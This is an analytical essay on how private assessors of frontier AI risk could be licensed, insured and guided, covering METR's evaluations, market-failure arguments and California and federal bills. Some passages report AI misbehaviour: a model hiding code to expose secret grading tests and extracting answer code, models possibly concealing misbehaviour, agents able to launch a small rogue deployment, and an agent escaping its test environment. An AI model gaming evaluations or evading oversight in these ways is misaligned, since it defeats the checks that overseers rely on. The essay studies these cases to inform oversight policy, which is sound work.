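# Licensing, insurance and guidance for private assessors of AI risk

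## What third-party AI risk assessment is and what its market lacks

Third-party AI risk assessment is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by an organisation outside that company. The aim is to find out what harm the system could do and how well the company guards against it. The outside organisations are called evaluators, auditors, verifiers or assessors, and "assessor" is the broadest term.

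The practice is only a few years old. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit and one of the best-known assessors. The list of model evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023, with GPT-4 and an early Claude model.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also test their own systems and know them better than any outsider does. But they are in a hurry to release them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this hurry puts pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign it off early, and that a close-knit internal team can stop noticing its own doubts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says more mildly that outside assessments may "in appropriate contexts" confirm a company's safety claims, add independent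 methods and fill gaps in expertise.

Licensing, insurance and guidance could make outside judgments easier to trust. A licence is a government's permission to do work that is otherwise forbidden. Insurance backs a finding with money. Guidance and standards describe good work.

### A model test in practice

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR access through an API (an interface for outside software) to the finished model and to a "railfree" variant, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

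The main test was a suite of software tasks used to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model that METR had run on the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended on how the cheating was scored.

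| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this conclusion, its most important, more on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-run trend in AI capabilities than on its own test.

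The testers took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. Their second difficulty was that a later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that a test before release cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

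METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Under an informal understanding, they checked only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

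### Tests, audits and certificates

A test of this kind measures what a model can do, usually within a narrow scope. In September 2026, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). It did not try to verify that Anthropic, the developer, had kept to its own risk thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its makers intend.

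Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Auditing a company is a larger job that can involve both. A qualified party systematically examines the company's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing of frontier developers, in the full sense they meant, did not yet exist.

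The closest thing to a third-party AI risk assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down.

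An assessor can also audit a company's reasoning. METR did this for two of Anthropic's risk reports, and ten days of API queries would probably not have produced either of its findings. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and found the conclusion inadequately supported, in part because Anthropic relied on a survey whose sample and questions made it weak evidence. METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

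A certifier declares that a product meets a published standard, for people who will never read the test report. BSI, the British standards and certification company, already sells a service that checks whether an AI system performs as intended. But a certificate is only as informative as its standard, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI as still under development. Developers also update frontier models constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that these updates can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

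An external test is easy to mistake for a certificate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated research as low and adds that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That claim is modest, but a hurried customer could take it to mean that METR had certified the models.

### Who does the work, and on what terms

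Specialist non-profits do much of the testing of frontier models. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio looks for biological risks, and Transluce focuses on what happens inside a model. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated the dedicated workforce at a few hundred full-time people, including those at government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20.

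Some leading AI developers hire audit and security firms for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants attest to how a company protects data, and for penetration tests, in which experts try to break into the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues call these practices mature. Scrutiny of dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), is much less developed.

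Certification companies such as BSI are part of a broader "AI assurance" industry, most of which never works with unreleased frontier models. The UK government counted over 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in the UK industry, though third-party assessors make up only a small share of it.

Governments also run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is the best resourced of those that Brundage and colleagues describe. It and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems that developers fixed before release.

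The developer usually decides whether an assessment happens. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to outside evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor, but no developer has to sign. Otherwise, the developer and assessor negotiate a confidential contract for each job, and regulators and the public rarely see its terms. The assessor's access seldom lasts more than a few weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Of the 15 entries on METR's list of model evaluations, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR did not need the developers' permission.

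Philanthropists and the developers both fund the work. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. It is unusually well funded, and its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Philanthropic support for the field as a whole is unpredictable and insufficient, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press.

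Assessors that charge no fees still depend on the companies they assess. In its pilot with four companies, METR let any participant withdraw without the public learning of it. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. In November, Anthropic could review and edit the summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR signed it off (METR, 2026).

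Some terms have improved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information than a model test does, and METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders know they cannot check the main conclusions themselves.

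### Why buyers cannot tell good assessments from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was the market for used cars, where bad cars are called "lemons".

The same reasoning applies to assessments. Suppose a bank wants to build on an AI model. A thorough assessment costs the assessor $400,000 and is worth $600,000 to the bank. A cursory one costs $50,000 and is worth $100,000. If the bank could tell them apart, it would buy the thorough one for between $400,000 and $600,000, and both sides would be better off.

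Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI risk assessment but cannot tell thorough assessors from cursory ones. It will pay only what an average assessment is worth, which is $350,000 if half the assessors are thorough. Thorough assessors cannot work for that price, so they leave the market. The bank realizes this, lowers its offer to $100,000 at most, and gets cursory work.

More generally, if a share *p* of assessors is thorough, they can stay only when

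600,000*p* + 100,000(1 − *p*) ≥ 400,000,

that is, when *p* is at least 0.6. With these numbers, good work survives only where it is already common.

A car buyer discovers a lemon within months, but a careless AI risk assessor can go years without being contradicted because catastrophic failures are rare. Even a serious evaluation gives only a lower limit on the harm a system could do, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The bank wants an accurate assessment, but a developer that commissions one may prefer a clean report, and whoever relies on that report had no say in choosing the assessor.

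The evidence supports only part of the lemons argument. The UK government calls the quality of assurance services "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This supports the premise that buyers cannot judge quality, but it does not show that good assessors are leaving. The British market has been growing, but that growth could come from good or bad assessors. Reputation is also a partial remedy. METR readily calls its own measurements unreliable, which gives readers some reason to believe it when it is confident. METR also charges nothing, so falling prices cannot drive it out, and the lemons argument applies best to assessors who depend on fees.

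Akerlof described a form of adverse selection. In insurance, this means that the people with the highest risks are the most eager to buy, as when people who know they are ill want health cover most. Lenient certificates can attract the wrong customers in the same way, because developers with weak safeguards have the most to gain from them. Brundage and colleagues see a related danger that careful developers will pay for safety while careless ones make similar claims at lower cost.

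Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a developer might cut back its monitoring after it buys liability insurance, which pays what the developer owes to people it has harmed. Unlike adverse selection, which affects who enters a deal, moral hazard affects how people behave afterwards.

### The four gaps

The market lacks proof of assessors' competence. The trade association techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) that British AI assurance had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. A new consortium has a year to draft a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics. Certificates for individual practitioners exist, but the UK government found their quality hard to establish, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

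Assessors in this market lack independence from their clients. An assessor who needs the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, whether or not the developer pays for the assessment.

No one is prepared to pay for assessors' errors. METR offered no guarantee with its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a customer who relied on them would have had little recourse if they were wrong. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies entirely.

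The market also lacks agreed methods. One test of one model gave a result of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on a scoring rule. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors differ in the threats they consider and often don't state their criteria for a pass. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, has begun to develop shared methods. According to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the network's July guidance covers repeatable tests that need no direct human judgment in the scoring, which excludes most of what an auditor of a company does.

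Licensing, insurance and guidance each address some of these gaps. A government that licenses assessors checks their competence and independence and can revoke their licenses. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed, set up a framework for assessors and a public register of them. An insurer pays when a finding is wrong, so it has a reason to check the finding. Guidance and standards give assessors common methods and give everyone else a basis for judging them.

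There are four main views on how to combine these instruments. The first is that governments should license private assessors and give their findings legal weight. The second is that insurers should be the assessors, since they would pay for the harm. The third is that standards and accreditation should come first, and licences only after that. Accreditation is a recognised body's formal finding that an assessor is competent under a published standard. The fourth is that a public body should inspect the private assessors or do the work in their place.

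## The case for licensing private assessors

The case for licensing rests on a division of labour in which elected governments decide how much harm is tolerable and private firms work out how to tell whether a developer is within that limit.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this arrangement, which they call "regulatory markets", to address two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "no help with biological weapons" into tests that a model must pass. Industry has that skill, but nobody elected it to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for faster progress.

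Two other versions followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, proposed "private governance". Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, turned the idea into model legislation while Ball was a fellow there. Fathom first called the licensed assessors "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations" and now calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs).

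### How the market would work

Hadfield and Clark work through the case of a terrorist who wants a frontier model's help to make a biological weapon. The government first announces a date by which it will license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its flaws. It also announces a second date, by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed company.

The government then states the outcome it wants, in this case as a principle. The assessor's work must justify high confidence that the best available attacks cannot make the model useful to someone producing listed toxins. An expert group at the licensing agency decides what "high confidence" means, judges the applicants and re-examines them often in the early years. Over time the group may replace the principle with numbers. In other fields the outcome could be a number from the start, such as an accident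 rate for self-driving cars.

Each developer would choose a licensed assessor and could switch to another. These assessors would have far more power than METR has today, because they could demand live data from a developer, order changes and collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark say they would not compete on how well they protect the public, because every licence holder would have to achieve the same outcome. That holds only if the government can tell whether assessors have achieved that outcome.

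Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write their own safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that passed would gain protection from some lawsuits. The commission could approve, investigate and bar assessors, but it would have no broad power to write rules, so that politicians could not use it for other ends.

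Fathom has moved to a position between the two. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for compulsory verification of catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a voluntary system for other harms to people and property.

In all three versions the government also checks the assessors. It might re-examine a random sample of their cases or attack a system they have passed, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of an assessor that fails. Under Ball's proposal, revocation also removes the legal protection of every developer the assessor has certified. Suppose companies A and B both use an assessor known to be lenient, and B's model causes a major harm. If the commission revokes the assessor's licence, A loses its protection too, so A has a reason to avoid lenient assessors.

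The commission could hesitate to impose this penalty. If half the industry used that assessor, revoking its license would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), an earlier version of their proposal, describes this problem in credit ratings. So many financial rules relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approved status was hard to believe.

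### Knowledge, speed and competition

The companies that build frontier models employ most of the people who know how those models fail. Clark and Hadfield hope that a licensed market would draw some of these people away from the developers. A developer's safety team could leave, set up as an assessor and sell its tests to the whole industry. Investors would back it because the law would guarantee it customers. Clark and Hadfield doubt that government engineers would invent as much, since governments are poor at taking the financial risks that invention requires.

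Ball is less pessimistic about public hiring. He grants that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able staff, but he worries more about money. Although the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, Congress has left it short of funds and dependent on outdated computer systems. An AI regulator could be underfunded too, while fees and philanthropy would pay for private assessors.

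The second argument is speed. An assessor who is accountable only for the outcome can replace a test as soon as it stops working, whereas a test prescribed by law remains required until the law is changed. At a workshop Fathom held in Paris in February 2026, panelists pointed out that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of turns of conversation. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that competition would push assessors towards tests closer to real use.

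But a government can write detailed tests quickly, as an example in Hadfield and Clark's paper shows. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a state standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. It is less clear whether these tests are good, and Hadfield and Clark say their effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. The argument from speed is stronger for revising tests than for writing the first ones.

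The third argument is that a monopoly regulator has no rival to show that its rules are needlessly slow or expensive. Ball also fears that every profession threatened by AI would try to influence a single AI regulator. Lawyers or doctors, for example, could press it to require a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with their work. Such lobbies would gain less by capturing one of several assessors with narrow remits. These assessors could also specialise, for instance in models whose weights anyone can download.

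Competition could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven assessors of facial recognition. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one puts test cases to a human jury. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the one that uses a jury, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that look only at training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries without the governments having to agree on a method. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* suggests something similar for American states, which could recognise each other's results as they do driver's licences. The usual alternative is for governments to agree on a uniform system, which is slow. Medical-device regulators began work on one in 1992, and their task force disbanded in 2011 without achieving it.

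The argument from competition is weakest for the most dangerous systems, because so few companies build them. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of assessors, because each assessor needs several clients and must be able to lose some. Fathom now accepts that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part of its scheme better than the compulsory part. Participants at its workshop also said that demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest. Requiring developers to buy assessments would create demand but would not increase the number of frontier developers. Competition for clients could also reward leniency, which is the most common objection to licensing private assessors.

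### Two schemes that already work this way

Governments relied on approved private verifiers long before anyone proposed them for AI. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, a 2012 law-review article, described their use in existing regulatory programmes.

Massachusetts has used licensed private assessors for contaminated land since 1993. A landowner who has to clean up a site hires a licensed site professional, typically an engineer or environmental scientist. The professional oversees the work and signs an opinion that the site meets the state's requirements. This closes the case without prior approval from the state. A state board sets an exam, requires eight years of experience on the standard route, and can take the licence away. Each year, the state's environmental agency must by law audit at least 20% of the sites that owe annual compliance fees. If an audit finds the work inadequate,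 the agency can order more work.

This is close to what the proponents want for AI. The state can act before anyone falls ill, because an official can read the file, take a fresh soil sample and compare it with a numerical limit. Most dangers from AI have no such limit yet, and two competent testers could disagree about what they had found.

The second scheme regulates lawyers in England and Wales. The Legal Services Act 2007 created the Legal Services Board, which oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers but does not regulate lawyers directly. Clark and Hadfield counted nine approved regulators. Anyone who wants to carry out one of six reserved activities, such as representing a client in the higher courts, needs a licence from one of them and pays its fees. The Board can intervene if a regulator seems likely to miss the objectives that Parliament set, and can seek to cancel its approval.

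New kinds of legal business gained about a third of the market within three to six years, and they tended to innovate more and satisfy more customers. The regulators changed little. Most had developed from the old professional bodies, and each was tied to a professional title, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to retrain. Firms could switch more easily than individuals, but they made up only about 10% of the market.

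The British scheme therefore shows that a government can supervise regulators instead of practitioners, and that this can open up a market. It offers little support for the claim that matters most for AI, that rival regulators invent better methods. Clark and Hadfield attribute this to the scheme's design, since nobody had planned for the regulators to compete.

### How long a lax assessor could escape notice

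A licence based on outcomes works only if the government can observe them, and for rare disasters that could take too long.

Suppose the government tolerates one serious harm per 10,000 product-years, where a product-year is one certified product in use for one year. An assessor certifies 50 products. If it does its job exactly to the standard, the expected number of harms per year is

50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005,

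or one every 200 years. Now suppose that another assessor, also with 50 products, is so lax that its products cause harm ten times as often. It can expect 0.05 harms a year, or one every 20 years. The chance that it gets through its first ten years with a perfect record is about 61%.

When a harm does occur, it could be bad luck. Over 60 years, even the assessor that meets the standard has a 26% chance of at least one. A cautious government might therefore revoke a licence only after two. If harms are independent and occur at a steady rate *r* per year, the chance of at least two in *T* years is

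1 − e^(−*rT*)(1 + *rT*).

After 60 years, the chance of punishment is 80% for the lax assessor and about 4% for the good one. So the government needs about 60 years to have a good chance of catching an assessor ten times worse than the standard while keeping the risk of punishing a good one below 5%. An assessor only twice as bad as the standard is far harder to catch.

| Harms per 10,000 product-years | Average wait for a harm, with 50 products | Time for an 80% chance of detection |
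|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tolerated rate) | 200 years | Does not apply |
| 2 | 100 years | About 1,800 years |
| 10 | 20 years | About 60 years |

Frontier developers replace their models within months, so no assessor would be doing the same work for 60 years. The problem is smaller when harms are common. If the tolerated rate were one per 100 product-years, the 60 years would fall to about seven months. Many of Hadfield and Clark's examples are common harms, including car accidents and fraudulent bank transactions, but harm from biological weapons is rare.

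Proponents would reply that a government need not wait for disasters to judge assessors. In the biological-weapons example, the expert group examines each assessor's systems and technology as well as its results. Hadfield and Clark also propose stress tests, which could save time. Suppose officials give an assessor 20 models, each with a hidden flaw. A good assessor finds 90% of such flaws and a lax one finds half. If officials revoke the licence of any assessor that misses five or more, they will catch the lax one more than 99% of the time and wrongly penalise the good one about 4% of the time. The test might take a few months.

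Medical device regulators in five countries already accept a single private audit of a manufacturer, and their joint programme sends observers to some of the audits. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say whether the audits were effective.

Officials could also count near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes its test environment but does no lasting damage. If there were 100 near misses for every serious harm, and the two rose and fell together, the 60 years would again become seven months. But developers would have to report them, and a lax assessor would have little reason to look for them. Investigations are also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing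 credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

The way a government pays assessors can help make them careful. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a game-theory model in which careful assessors lose one unit of money per client and careless ones break even. A flat government subsidy does not remove the careless assessors' advantage, because both kinds receive it. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught also fails. Developers notice how hard an assessor is looking and behave well when it looks hard, so a careful assessor catches few unsafe developers and earns little.

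Bova and colleagues recommend paying every assessor unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. In a simplified version, let the payment be *g* and let *q* be the chance that the government discovers a careless assessor's failure. Careful work then pays better when

*g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *q*), or *gq* > 1.

If the government discovers one failure in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost of careful work. In the paper's simulations, regulatory markets balanced safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation. That result depends on the government discovering a large share of failures, and on developers being able to see how careful their assessor is.

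### Whether a government that can police assessors needs them

The case for private assessors begins with the claim that governments lack the expertise to judge frontier AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who would rather give the assessor's job to insurers, replies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that policing assessors takes a public body able to second-guess technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies. He thinks this dependence undermines the whole idea, because a government with such a body would have much less reason to outsource the work.

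Hadfield and Clark's partial answer is that a government might have to oversee only five or ten assessors instead of 1,000 companies. The assessors would also give the government several sources of data to compare, and each would have a reason to report a rival that cheated. This argument is persuasive for AI in hiring or banking, where there are thousands of companies. It is much weaker for frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than assessors.

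A better answer is that checking a test is usually easier than inventing one. In the example above, officials had to plant 20 flaws and count how many the assessor found, but they did not have to develop a method for finding them or apply it to every new model on the market. A small expert team could do this checking, while a regulator that tested everything itself would need a large one. But officials can plant only the kinds of flaw they already understand, so an assessor could pass every such test and still miss a new danger. Noticing that its methods were falling behind would take real expertise.

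Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts and a proper budget for oversight. They also say their scheme cannot supply the political will to regulate. American aviation is an example of too little oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' staff certify some of their own work on its behalf. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2015 government audit which found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 of these staff, had reviewed the work of nine in a year.

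Weil's objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, because a government can be good enough to check assessors without being able to replace them. But it fully applies to a government with almost no expertise in AI. The UK, whose AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, could probably oversee private assessors well. Connecticut has given its consumer-protection department the job of approving up to five assessors, and the department would probably have to build most of that expertise from scratch.

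## What the licensing laws and bills require

No American state has fully enacted the market that Hadfield and Clark propose. California will approve assessors but won't require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires audits. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would combine official approval of assessors with a requirement to use them, but only for the largest companies.

Official approval can take forms other than a licence. A designation is an official finding that an assessor qualifies, but assessors without one may still do the same work. Registration puts an assessor on a public list. California's new register works partly like a licensing scheme, because unregistered auditors will have to stop some of their work.

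### What has passed and what is pending

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme for designating IVOs. AB 1405, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to run a public register of AI auditors.

SB 813 began much closer to Fathom's model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. In one, California's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and withdraw the certificate of any model that fell short. A later version would have had a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission oversee assessors and write standards for their work. Legislators removed the certificates, the commission and the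 state-written standards before the bill passed. Summaries from before 24 August 2026 describe a scheme that California did not adopt.

Connecticut's scheme is a pilot, and its cap of five IVOs keeps the consumer-protection department's workload small. The cap also limits the competition that is supposed to improve assessors' methods, because a sixth assessor with a better test would have to wait for a place. Virginia's law only orders a study of the idea.

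Illinois started by creating demand for assessors through SB 315, which mandates annual audits, while California is deciding who is fit to do audits before it requires any.

The federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party, and was still with two House committees in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

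The EU AI Act of 2024 uses an older European system in which national authorities approve private organisations, called notified bodies, to check certain products before their makers may sell them. Notified bodies already check medical devices and many other goods.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises assessors | Government Operations Agency | The same agency | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department | An authority in each member state |
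| Main conditions | Expertise, staff, independence | Information and an annual fee | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Competence, independence and liability insurance |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | Yes, if "very large" | For some high-risk systems |
| Access to the developer | Left to contract | Left to contract | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Documents, data and, as a last resort, the model |
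| Who receives the findings | Left to contract | The audited company | The government and the developer at once | The provider; the authority learns of certificates granted and refused |
| How authorisation ends | Suspension or termination | Removal from the register | Revocation | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | A year after the first suitable licence | December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk duties |

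### What an assessor has to show

An applicant under SB 813 must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must write the detailed criteria and consider at least whether the applicant can assess AI risks, whether it has expert staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the assessed company's control.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. A developer therefore could not offer $500,000 for a favourable report and nothing for a critical one, though it could still pay for a critical report and hire someone else the following year. SB 813 also requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, so it will have to decide harder cases, such as METR's free computing credit.

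The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help with the standards and criteria. This is a sensible way to find expertise that the agency lacks, but it lets the assessors' future clients help decide who is qualified to assess them. The law also requires the agency to look at existing standards and align its criteria with them where practicable.

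AB 1405 requires much less of new auditors. An auditor gives the agency its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, a written procedure that names the standards it applies, and a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits. The bill requires no examination or minimum experience, whereas Massachusetts requires both of the professionals who sign off on contaminated land.

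Most of AB 1405's protection comes from its rules on conduct. An auditor may not audit a system that it helped to design, or take on work for which it lacks the specialised skills. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the work under review. Staff may not seek a job with the client while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can apply for a job with a client days after giving it a favourable report.

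A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards counts as having met AB 1405's independence rules, and California's accountancy board investigates any complaint. This spares accountants a second set of rules, and their professional standards require competence, but a board set up to police financial work would have to judge whether an accountant understood a frontier model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the strictest requirements of the American texts. An applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The plan would cover the applicant's tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to fix problems and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element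 of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers would advise on these decisions.

An IVO would judge adequacy by whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

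Hadfield and Clark want an elected government to decide how much risk is tolerable. This definition leaves much of that decision to the IVO. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost $400 billion. The expected loss is

0.1 × $400 billion = $40 billion,

so an assessor who simply multiplied would pass it. Another assessor could reasonably refuse to treat a likely profit and a possible massacre as the same kind of quantity. The test also tolerates more danger from a more useful model, and the developer would have the best information about usefulness and every reason to exaggerate it. The Under Secretary could narrow these differences, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. But two licensed IVOs might still reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

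A European notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and may not advise them. It must also carry liability insurance unless its member state accepts liability. None of the three American texts requires an assessor to carry insurance.

### Which developers must use an assessor

SB 813 states that no one has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. Assessors may want the designation because it would help them win clients, and a court may consider an audit if someone later sues the developer. Those benefits may attract careful companies, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to hire an IVO.

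AB 1405 doesn't create a duty to hire an auditor either, but from 1 January 2029 no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It would probably include an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already makes it publish. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol probably wouldn't qualify because it measured what a model could do, so much of today's model testing could continue without registration. An IVO that conducts covered audits will also have to register.

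The register will matter more if California starts to require audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two laws as a first step towards that and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would impose duties in three tiers, and a company in a higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below. The lowest tier depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other two also depend on revenue and spending on AI development, both counted over the previous three years and including affiliated companies.

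| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations | A public report with each new model; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; an annual audit; registration with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

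A start-up with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would need the annual audit but not the IVO. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that this approach would reach only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But revenue and spending are only a rough guide to a model's danger. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training became cheaper, a company could build an equally dangerous model and remain in a lower tier.

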